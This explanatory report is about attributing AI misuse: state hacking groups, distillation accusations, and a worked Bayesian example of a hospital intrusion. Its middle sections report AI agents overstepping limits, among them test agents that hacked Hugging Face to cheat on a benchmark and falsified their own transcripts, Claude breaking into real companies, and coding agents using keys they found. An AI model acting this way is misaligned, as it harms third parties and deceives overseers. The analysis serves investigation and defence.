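Sometimes an account's activity matches something that happens outside the AI company. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the hacking group UNC6418 use Gemini to look for particular email addresses and sensitive account credentials. Shortly afterward, the group sent deceptive emails to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. The match between the accounts searched for and the accounts emailed connects the Gemini user to the senders much more firmly than timing alone would.

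Google's evidence about Temp.HEX, another group based in China, was weaker. The group used Gemini and other AI tools to research people in Pakistan and later included similar targets in a campaign, but Google didn't see it attack the same people. Many groups are interested in Pakistan, so the similarity alone wouldn't be enough to connect the research to the campaign.

Published text can provide an even closer match. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state media outlet, that was identical to text Claude had written. If Claude's log of the text predates its publication, the user or someone they gave it to probably passed it to the outlet. That person might be an employee or a freelancer who sells articles to several clients.

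In February, Anthropic used timing to help attribute over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about four-fifths of the total for the three companies. It first connected the accounts to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then confirmed the timing against the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, nearly half of the accounts' traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

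The quick switch is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't point to MiniMax in particular, because any company copying Claude would want the newest version. The roadmap match is more specific, but AI companies release models every few months, so a long campaign is likely to overlap with some company's launch. The match would be stronger evidence if the prompts also concentrated on unusual skills that MiniMax was about to announce.

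In Xiaomi's case, most of the distillation began just as a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect conversations with developers around the world. The timing would also fit if Xiaomi had started the trial to attract customers and decided later to reuse their conversations.

A user can delay requests to hide a connection with an event, or time them to fake one. Someone could frame MiniMax by timing requests to match its public roadmap, but that seems an unlikely reason to pay for 13 million exchanges.

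The hospital can compare its own logs with the three accounts. Suppose a hospital server produced an unusual error message at 2:14 one morning, and someone pasted it into the consultancy's account at 2:15. That person was probably looking at the hospital's systems at the time. They could be the intruder or a technician trying to repair the server, so investigators should check whether any of the hospital's contractors had hired the consultancy.

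### Asking other companies and outside researchers

An AI company can see only part of what a user does. It may have the draft of a propaganda article without knowing who published it, while a journalist who knows the publisher may never have seen the account.

Anthropic's investigation of a case in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The tip led to a Russian-speaking user who produced material for a radio station in the capital, Bangui. Most of the material looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an influence organization believed to be controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

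Anthropic learned of the Kenyan marketer from OpenAI, which had seen suspicious activity by a returning offender on its own platform. This information let Anthropic find the account on Claude but not name its user. Two companies can recognize the same behavior even if both have a false identity on file.

AI companies may also have copies of the same text. Anthropic says Zhipu collected answers to hacking puzzles from another US company's best model and asked Claude to grade them. Those answers should appear in both companies' logs, if both still have the text. The other company could search its logs for the answers, find the accounts that received them, and compare those accounts' payment details and addresses with those of the Claude accounts. Anthropic says it shares its findings with other AI companies, but doesn't say whether anyone made this comparison.

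Outside evidence that helps identify a user can be years old. When Anthropic investigated a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, it concluded that the company S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, or someone working for it, had built the platform. The platform's features closely resembled those in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. The brochure came from leaked Colombian military files, not an ordinary sales campaign, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that a competitor copied the features.

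The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection. Distillers divide their work among these services, so each may see only a small part of it. But companies may hesitate to share customer data with competitors, and some logs may be gone by the time they agree.

Users would find it difficult to plant matching evidence at several companies. Misleading evidence could still match by accident, because a relay might supply all of a user's accounts and leave the same payment details at each company.

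A more common problem is counting the same evidence twice. The Next Web and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* both describe a Russian espionage case, but they rely on Anthropic for the attribution, so an investigator who cited all three would still have only one source for it.

### Identifying a Russian espionage group

An actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude to help develop malware, send deceptive emails and steal data from governments and defense organizations. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

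One of the operators was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". A handle can lead investigators to the same person's accounts on forums and code-sharing sites, but anyone can adopt it. Speaking Russian is also limited evidence that the operator worked for a government, since many criminals and many Ukrainians speak it.

The targets are more informative. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defense companies. The group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It targeted WhatsApp accounts too, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

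Someone impersonating Russian spies could choose a few Ukrainian targets, but would have less reason to spend days studying a drone component. A criminal might study one if there was a buyer. The group also broke into a North African government technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records, which a criminal could sell. Russian intelligence could want those records too, so the theft doesn't contradict the attribution, but it fits the drone theme less well.

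Outside reporting provided another connection. The group compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that delivered malware, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. If Microsoft reached its conclusions from the victims' side, without Anthropic's help, the two companies' findings support each other. But other attackers can copy a method once it is public.

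Investigators used to treat technical skill as a sign of state backing. Anthropic says this no longer works because AI lets individuals build tools and attack many victims at once, as the French-speaking hacktivist did with stolen keys. If the hospital's intruder used sophisticated custom malware, investigators should be less willing than before to conclude that a government paid for it.

Anthropic's wording about Midnight Blizzard is fairly cautious. "Consistent with" means that the evidence fits that group but could also fit others. Anthropic gives no confidence level for this case, though it does for several others in the same report.

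### Replies and doubts

Public accusations of distillation have become more detailed over time. In January 2025 David Sacks, Donald Trump's new AI and crypto adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models, but he gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused actors based mostly in China of hiding behind proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By September, Anthropic and the US agencies had published company names, dates and the models involved.

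China's foreign ministry, like its embassy, rejected the agencies' advisory. It urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and spokesperson Mao Ning said China's progress in AI came from its own technological strength.

Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered Anthropic's accusation in June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian also said that distillation is common throughout the industry, which is true and which Anthropic accepts, but this doesn't address who opened the fake accounts. Tian may also have an interest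 in the dispute, since Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports US limits on selling advanced chips to China. In February, it argued that the distillation campaigns strengthened the case for those limits. These interests don't make its attributions wrong, but they are a good reason to want someone else to check them. An accused company would also find it hard to rebut a metadata match without knowing which metadata Anthropic used.

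Lawfare notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attacks in February 2026. Their reports make it more plausible that the practice is widespread, but they can't confirm who was behind a particular set of Claude accounts.

The US agencies named five of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report, leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and added StepFun. The agencies don't make clear whether they had separate evidence, such as intercepted messages, or relied on records from Anthropic. Their agreement adds much less support for Anthropic's conclusions if they relied on its records.

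The dates in their advisory also conflict. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek couldn't have used either one for the original R1, which the agencies date to early 2025. The agencies may have combined evidence about several versions of DeepSeek's models, or given the wrong end date. The error makes the list unreliable as a record of which models DeepSeek copied and when, but it doesn't clear DeepSeek of copying.

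The agencies add that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but give no reason for this at that point. Even if they are right, a government can know about a campaign without ordering or paying for it, so an investigator would need more evidence to call the Chinese government the sponsor.

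## Checking whether any human directed the activity

Suppose investigators trace the shared 40-word instruction to an agent that the consultancy's director runs on a rented machine. They would then know that the agent sent the questions about the hospital, but not whether anyone told it to attack the hospital.

The director may have controlled each step, reading every answer before typing the next request. Or the director may have delegated the attack, choosing the hospital as a target and leaving agents to break in. The attack may also have been undirected, meaning that no person chose to attack anyone. For example, someone might have asked an agent to collect hospital price lists for a client, and the agent might have broken in because that looked like the quickest way to get them.

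Long pauses between requests suggest a person at a keyboard, while a steady stream all night suggests software. But timing alone can't show whether a person chose the software's target, because an agent can work at the same speed either way. To tell a delegated attack from an undirected one, investigators need the opening instruction and, if possible, a record of how the agent chose the hospital.

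### Agents that work while their owners are away

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates in Hunan, delegated much of its work. Anthropic says the group had thirteen agents that visited chosen websites on a schedule and downloaded material, including from public US military and government pages such as contract postings. Another program summarized the material in the style of an intelligence report and sent the summaries to a portal. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, and some of its collection and research continued while its members were away.

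A schedule like this weakens an alibi. Suppose one of the students sat an exam from nine to eleven, and the group's account sent 300 requests during those two hours. The exam would clear the student if a person had to type each request, but not if a scheduled job sent them. In that case, investigators should ask who created or last changed the job, and when. A job that runs every hour also doesn't reveal its owner's time zone, although the times when someone edited its instructions might.

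GTG-10007 also did some work by hand, which Anthropic says was only against victims inside China. Its automated programs looked for targets around the world. Investigators should therefore judge human direction separately for each activity, because typed commands in a break-in at a Chinese company don't show that anyone typed the requests about a foreign ministry.

The group's scanning program is a borderline case. The operators told it which kinds of organization to look for. It searched for exposed systems, and each round of findings added targets for the next, so a particular agency could have ended up on the list without any operator typing its name. This still counts as delegation, because people chose the category and built a program to find weaknesses in it. But an accurate report would say only that the operators chose the category.

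The attackers Anthropic catches seem to delegate often to AI agents. Agents carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its report, including those of the Russian group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But Anthropic's investigators look for people who misuse Claude, so their cases are a poor guide to how often agents attack without a person choosing the target.

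### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to by anyone. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied their program packages, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test.

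Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack activity, which ran from July 9 to July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but the company didn't know which model the system used. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

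OpenAI's staff chose the test and started the agents, but the published investigations show no sign that anyone chose Hugging Face as a target. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agents were "rogue" because they went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not because they had developed malicious goals of their own. He also rejected the idea that they had just done what they were told, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

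Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents came to carry out the attack. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

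An investigator who found the message board without knowing where it came from could easily have mistaken its messages for the work of a manager with a large staff. One agent handed out hundreds of tasks to others and wrote about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents recruited others for risky experiments, and they developed standard words for telling each other to stop or wait.

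An order in a log may not have come from a person. Investigators have to trace the orders back to the first one, which in this case was a test prompt from OpenAI. If the consultancy's agent received the instruction "map the hospital's network" from another agent, investigators would need to know what the other agent had been asked to do.

### What the outside accounts would have shown

The agents reached Hugging Face through other people's accounts and machines. On July 28, OpenAI said the agents had found publicly exposed credentials and used them to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and staging area and another to store data, and they only read material in the remaining two.

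OpenAI gave more detail in a technical report in August. One of the accounts belonged to a customer of a storage service that the report calls Organization 1. On the evening of July 9 the agents found the customer's leaked credential in a public archive of pasted text, and 45 minutes later they were uploading files with it. They kept using the account until July 13.

They also took over a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using to run a cybersecurity test application. Modal itself was not hacked, and Hugging Face amended its account to make this clear (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI says the application required no login, but it also mentions an API key for the application in its list of events. If there was no login, the application's owner would have had no user record to check.

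On July 10 the agents found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. They later took more credentials from Hugging Face's own systems.

The companies haven't published their customer records, but OpenAI's description suggests roughly what they would contain.

| Whose records | What they would probably show | Whom they would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Organization 1 | A valid credential uploading files for four days | The customer who leaked it |
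| Modal | A customer's container connecting to many outside services | The customer who built the application |
| Hugging Face's user accounts | Valid tokens creating repositories and uploading datasets | The users who exposed their tokens |
| Hugging Face's VPN | A new machine joining with genuine credentials | Hugging Face's own staff or services |
| OpenAI's customer accounts | Probably nothing, because the agents were part of an internal test | Nobody |

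Anyone who relied on the names in these records would have suspected several innocent customers and missed OpenAI. The last row is a particular problem because if Hugging Face had asked OpenAI to search its customers' requests for signs of the attack, OpenAI might truthfully have replied that it had found none.

Network addresses would have been a better lead, but the agents often reached Hugging Face indirectly. They sent some requests through a public service that takes screenshots of web pages, so those requests would have appeared to come from that service's address. They also controlled the hijacked servers by leaving commands in a public Hugging Face dataset, which the servers checked every five seconds. In the network logs, much of this would have looked like traffic from Hugging Face's servers to Hugging Face.

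Hugging Face got its best evidence from the container at Modal, where it recovered some of the agents' logs while stopping the attack. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That averages one action every 22 seconds, so it is very unlikely that one person was typing the commands. A person could still have chosen Hugging Face as the target and left agents to do the rest.

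### How OpenAI recognized its own agents

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and then to the account at Organization 1, where the agents had stored files.

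On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a conference talk by OpenAI, this was when OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

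Hugging Face also reported that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had come up in its own investigation.

These matches vary in strength. If the two credentials were among the tokens that anyone could find online, a second intruder might have copied them. If they came from inside Hugging Face's systems, a coincidence is much less likely. OpenAI doesn't say which they were, and treats the match as a sign of a possible connection. The server name was also ambiguous, because an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and attacked from its server would have left the same name behind. The shared storage account considerably strengthened the evidence for a connection, since two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to keep stolen files in the same stranger's account.

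Investigators resolved the remaining doubt using OpenAI's internal records, which contained the test prompts, the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. The records showed who had started the agents and how the agents had chosen Hugging Face. Outside companies had none of this material except the part that Hugging Face recovered from Modal.

OpenAI might easily have taken longer to make the connection. On June 27 its responders linked an earlier alert to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5 they found that someone or something had taken over Artifactory, but the managers responsible for incident response didn't grasp the importance of the message board. The alert on July 19 came from separate attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If those attacks had stopped on July 13, OpenAI would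 have had the relevant records but less reason to look at them.

### Accounts that agents opened for themselves

Other tests also produced intrusions that no human directed. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations, in some cases as early as April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published, and neither had detected the intrusion.

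In four of the six runs, a person had asked Claude to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. Anthropic had wrongly stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The real company was attacked, although nobody had asked Claude to target it.

In another run, Claude decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, but the first email providers it tried required a phone number. Claude tried to get money to pay for a number and failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it, opened the PyPI account and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An investigator who started from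 PyPI's customer record would have found an email address that no person had registered.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. In one test, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. It also sent some traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Agents in later runs found and reused accounts and instructions it had left behind.

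One agent had played the colleagues who used those accounts, and some of the later activity came from different agents that had never had contact with a human accomplice. GitHub's records might still suggest a small group of colleagues returning over several days. Investigators normally treat a return to the same account as a sign of the same user, but agents can inherit an account from otherwise unrelated agents.

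All these agents were in tests with reduced safeguards, and AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behavior elsewhere. But undirected intrusions are easier to find in tests, where someone keeps full transcripts and may read them.

### Could an agent be the unknown customer?

The testers supplied the model that the agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI ran on. An agent would need its own access only if its owner's access ran out, or if it was trying to keep running after its owner had stopped it. It might then use a stolen key or buy access from a relay, and its requests would appear under someone else's name.

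No public report appears to describe an agent that stole model access from a stranger or bought it from a reseller without a person asking it to. The idea that false accounts could be hiding such agents is therefore inferred from things agents have done separately.

The closest case comes from *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), an account by a developer posting as dev112. The developer gave ten sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a large batch of images and videos to analyze and told them to keep working until they finished. When one session used up its subscription quota, it wrote programs that sent requests straight to OpenAI's API, using a key from a settings file in the same folder. It sent 1,917 requests in a day, costing about $453, and also used the developer's Google key.

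Codex's request log didn't include these requests because they were sent by programs Codex had written. The developer learned of them from the billing page. OpenAI's customer record would have correctly listed the account holder, key and card, but the developer could still have truthfully said that nobody had asked for the requests.

Sloan (2026), in *Rifling the drawers*, quotes another user whose agent found and used OpenAI and OpenRouter keys instead of the subscriptions it was supposed to use. Both agents used their owners' keys to do their owners' work, so neither stole from a stranger. But if an agent will use any key it can find, it might also use a stranger's key left in the same folder.

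Agents have also moved to stolen keys in attacks that people directed. Anthropic says the Russian-speaking criminal who took an AI vendor's keys switched to them automatically, which suggests that software made the change. The criminal also used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, with automated steps to get through their identity checks. Software can therefore automate much of the process of obtaining access, though a person chose the goal in this case.

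Paying for access would be another obstacle for an AI agent acting on its own. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that began earning cryptocurrency without being told to. An agent might not need to earn much to pay for access. At the lowest relay price Lenhard found, about two cents per dollar of usage, the $453 of requests in the Codex case would have cost roughly $9.

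An agent could use a relay that requires payment but no identification as easily as a person could. In either case, the relay's records would show a prepaid balance, a key and the address of a rented server. If the hospital's investigators obtained those records, they would probably describe the intruder, accurately, as "an unknown customer", and most readers would imagine a person even if it was an agent.

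Stolen keys could hide an agent in much the same way. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers took a key from METR in March 2026 and used $600,000 worth of credits, and that METR didn't notice for weeks. Human thieves and their customers are by far the most likely explanation, and nothing suggests otherwise. But the case shows that a lot of unidentified activity can take place under one organization's name before anyone asks who is responsible.

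Hugging Face's first disclosure shows that such natural explanations can be wrong. It correctly said that agents had carried out the attack, but neither of the two sources it suggested was the actual one, a test inside an AI company. Schneier argues that the same incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Officials might have mistaken an accident for a deliberate attack by a foreign state.

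An unknown customer is still much more likely to be a person, or software doing what a person wanted, than an agent acting for itself, because most relay customers seem to be ordinary people. Even an agent acting for itself starts on somebody's machine, and the machine's owner may notice a bill, an alert or a missing key. In the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the organization that had started the agents eventually identified them from its own records.

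That last point is weaker than it looks, because those are the only cases we could expect to know about. If an agent had no owner, or its owner didn't keep or check transcripts, its activity would probably still be recorded as the work of an unidentified person.

### If OpenAI's records had not existed

If agents had attacked Hugging Face in the same way but using stolen access to a model or a private copy of one, investigators would have had to look elsewhere for the opening instruction.

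| How the agents reached a model | Who might have the opening instruction | What would be harder to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen key | The AI company, while it keeps the text, and whoever runs the agents' machine | Who started the agents |
| A relay | The relay, and the AI company in pieces spread over several accounts | Who started the agents, and which requests belong together |
| A private copy of the model | Only whoever runs the machine | Almost everything except what the agents did to their victims |

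If the key had been stolen, Hugging Face would first have had to work out which AI company to ask. It could have given several companies the name of the Organization 1 account and asked each to search its logs. If the right company kept text for 30 days, on August 8 it would have started deleting the requests from July 9, unless a classifier had flagged them.

A single surviving request might be enough to show whether a human directed the activity. Agent software often resends earlier text, so a request from the middle of the attack could still contain the opening instruction. But long-running agents may replace old text with a summary, and if an agent takes orders from another agent, its requests would contain only those orders.

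Hosted models also have safeguards, which OpenAI had switched off for its test. OpenAI says its normal systems would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Safeguards also led Anthropic's models to refuse much of the work when Hugging Face's own staff tried to use them to analyze the attack, according to Forlini. Agents using a stolen key would probably have been refused in the same way and left flagged text that the AI company could keep for longer. Anthropic's September report shows that attackers sometimes get past these safeguards.

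A private copy of a model would have no such safeguards unless its owner added them, and no AI company would have a log. Investigators would have only the victim's records, the logs from the container at Modal, and any payments for the machines that ran the model. They could still have inferred something about the goal from the logs. The only customer content the agents opened at Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, which would have suggested that the attacker was running one of those tests or wanted the answers.

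This wouldn't have shown whether a person chose the target. An agent would go after those datasets whether it was trying to cheat on a test on its own initiative or a developer had told it to steal the answers. Hugging Face concluded on July 27 that the agents were trying to cheat, but OpenAI had already come forward and helped with the analysis by then, so it's hard to know what Hugging Face would have concluded alone.

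### When a person blames the agent

A guilty person can use the same uncertainty as an excuse. If the consultancy's director says "I only asked for price lists," the Hugging Face case makes that easier to believe than it would have been a year earlier. The director could also have planted an innocent instruction on the rented machine after the attack, so a copy that the AI company recorded when the instruction was sent would be much better evidence.

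Even a genuine instruction may be misleading. Anthropic's testers mistakenly told Claude that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. An attacker could make the same claim deliberately, both to persuade a model to break into a real company and to have an excuse afterwards. Investigators should check whether the instruction contains details of the real target, such as its network addresses, that someone setting up an exercise would have no reason to include.

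They should also find out what happened to the patient files. An agent looking for price lists might copy the files and then ignore them. If someone opened the files over the following week, sorted the patients by wealth and sent the hospital a ransom demand, a person was probably involved at some point. That person may have ordered the break-in, or may only have found the stolen files on the machine and used them. The time of the first human action would help show which happened, and the best place to look for it is the login records of the rented machine, not the requests to the model.

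## Weighing the evidence and stating who was responsible

Suppose the hospital's investigators are left with three explanations: someone working for a state directed the intrusion, criminals directed it, or an AI agent broke in without any person choosing the hospital. Based on past attacks on hospitals, they give these explanations starting probabilities of 30, 65 and 5 percent. All figures in this example are invented. The investigators now have to decide how far each clue should change those probabilities.

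### Updating the odds

For each clue, investigators should ask how likely it would be if each explanation were true. Dividing one of these probabilities by another gives a likelihood ratio. If a clue is four times as likely under one explanation as under another, it multiplies the odds in favor of the first by four. If it is equally likely under both, the odds stay the same, however suspicious the clue looks.

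The relay in the intruder's second script has a Chinese-language website. Suppose a state actor would use such a relay 60 percent of the time, and criminals or an undirected agent would use one 50 percent of the time. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.18 for a state, 0.325 for criminals and 0.025 for an undirected agent. Dividing each result by their total, 0.53, gives new probabilities of about 34, 61 and 5 percent, which are close to the starting values of 30, 65 and 5 percent.

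Investigators then find that metadata from the consultancy's account matches staff at a state research institute. Most state hackers would hide such a connection, so suppose this clue would appear only 20 percent of the time if a state were responsible. Under the other two explanations it would appear 1 percent of the time, perhaps because a staff member was committing crimes privately. The clue is unlikely under every explanation, but it is 20 times as likely if a state was responsible, so the probability of a state actor rises to about 91 percent.

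The 1 percent figure holds only if hardly anybody would plant the metadata. If criminals sometimes copy names from the institute's website to mislead investigators, the same match might appear in 5 percent of cases where no state is involved. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 20 to 4.

| Evidence considered | State actor | Criminals | No human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 65% | 5% |
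| Chinese-language relay | 34% | 61% | 5% |
| Relay and metadata, if planting is very rare | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Relay and metadata, if planting is more common | 67% | 30% | 2% |

Nobody can look up how often criminals plant metadata. If investigators think 1 percent and 5 percent are equally plausible, they can use 3 percent, which puts the probability of a state actor at about 77 percent. They would do better to find out whether the match was only a name or was a login from the institute's own network.

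The result also depends on the starting figures. If investigators had begun with a 10 percent chance of a state actor and an 85 percent chance of criminals, the same clues would have put the chance of a state actor at 73 percent if planted clues were rare and 35 percent if they were more common. Readers can't see this from the final figure alone, so a report should also give the starting figures.

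Multiplying in this way also assumes that each clue adds new information. If a newspaper repeats the metadata match and investigators count it as a second match, their estimate rises from 91 percent to more than 99 percent, even though they have no new evidence.

### Clues that investigators overrate

A relay's country is weak evidence of its user's country, because low prices attract customers from many places. If the investigators had instead assumed that criminals and undirected agents would use a Chinese-language relay only 5 percent of the time, that clue alone would have raised the probability of a state actor from 30 to 84 percent. The Russian defense data that reached Claude through DeepSeek came from a Russian IT operator, so correctly identifying the sender as a Chinese company would not have revealed the author's nationality.

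Blaming the key's owner is another mistake. The freight firm's key would appear in the log whether an employee or a thief had used it, so the match has a likelihood ratio of one.

Technical skill used to be a better clue to state involvement. Suppose 60 percent of state intrusions once involved sophisticated custom malware, compared with 10 percent of criminal ones. Finding such malware would then have multiplied the odds of a state actor by six. If AI has since raised the criminal figure to 50 percent, finding it now multiplies those odds by only 1.2, the same as for the relay.

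Anthropic now considers intent, not sophistication, the main difference between states and other attackers. An attacker's techniques can also mislead investigators. In TechTarget's *Case study*, the security author Jon DiMaggio says that ransomware gangs study published research on state hackers and copy the hackers' techniques.

Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic credits a China-based user who researched directed-energy weapons with "state-grade tradecraft". It cites the user's broad research, ranking of sources by credibility and use of formal analytic methods, but an AI model can help almost anyone with those. The user's briefings for senior party, military or security leaders are better evidence of a connection to the state.

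Intent is harder to observe than skill because investigators have to infer it from whom the attackers target and how they use the stolen data. A ransom demand would point to criminals, and a search for the medical records of army officers would suggest espionage. Some attackers may want both money and intelligence.

Investigators can also go wrong by leaving "no human direction" off the list of possible explanations. In the example, its probability falls below 1 percent after the metadata match. Suppose investigators then recover an opening instruction that asks only for hospital price lists. They would expect to find this half the time if the agent was undirected, but only 1 percent of the time otherwise, as a planted excuse. The probability of no human direction then rises to about 24 percent. If they had started it at zero, no evidence could have raised it. Hugging Face's first disclosure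 similarly left a test inside an AI company off its list of possible sources of the attack on the company.

This explanation probably still gets too little weight in the example. If the institute's staff had started an agent for some harmless purpose and it had attacked the hospital on its own, it could have left the same metadata as a deliberate state operation.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Outsiders may see little of this reasoning, as a case from 2025 shows. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002, which used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

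Anthropic has expressed different degrees of certainty about who was responsible. In its full report, it stated as fact that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had reached this conclusion with "high confidence". In September 2026, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored activity. It didn't say whether it had become less certain or had just chosen its words less carefully.

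The 2025 report gives much more detail about how people directed the operation. They entered the targets, then approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, citing request rates of several operations per second.

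Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the attack was, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). That dispute has little bearing on who sponsored the attack, because a state could have ordered it whether Claude did 90 percent of the work or half of it.

The report gives almost no evidence of a link to the Chinese state. It says the attackers seem to have handed their access to other teams, which suggests an organization, but criminals also pass access to one another. Most of the tools were open source, so anyone could have downloaded them.

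Jacob Klein of Anthropic gave more reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday.

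The working hours are weak evidence. Several countries share China's time zone, and employees of a private contractor would keep the same hours as civil servants. The holiday narrows the possibilities more, though it was a single gap in activity. The infrastructure overlap could be the strongest evidence, but its value depends on how distinctive the shared servers were and whether investigators had identified the earlier hackers correctly. Klein didn't give those details, and said he couldn't disclose everything that pointed to China.

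Critics objected to these omissions. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise. These are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other organizations can look for in their own systems. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. Answers to her questions would have helped explain the method of attack but done little to identify the attackers.

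Somebody also gave Claude the report and asked whether it contained any proof of Chinese state sponsorship. Claude replied that it contained "no evidence whatsoever", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. That fairly describes the published report, but Claude had no access to the evidence Anthropic withheld. China's foreign ministry likewise said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

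Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use Claude, an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted the publicity. They may have, but this theory is hard to test because hiding and getting caught would both count as signs of a state. The choice also looks less odd now that Anthropic has reported many other government-linked users who seem to have simply found Claude useful.

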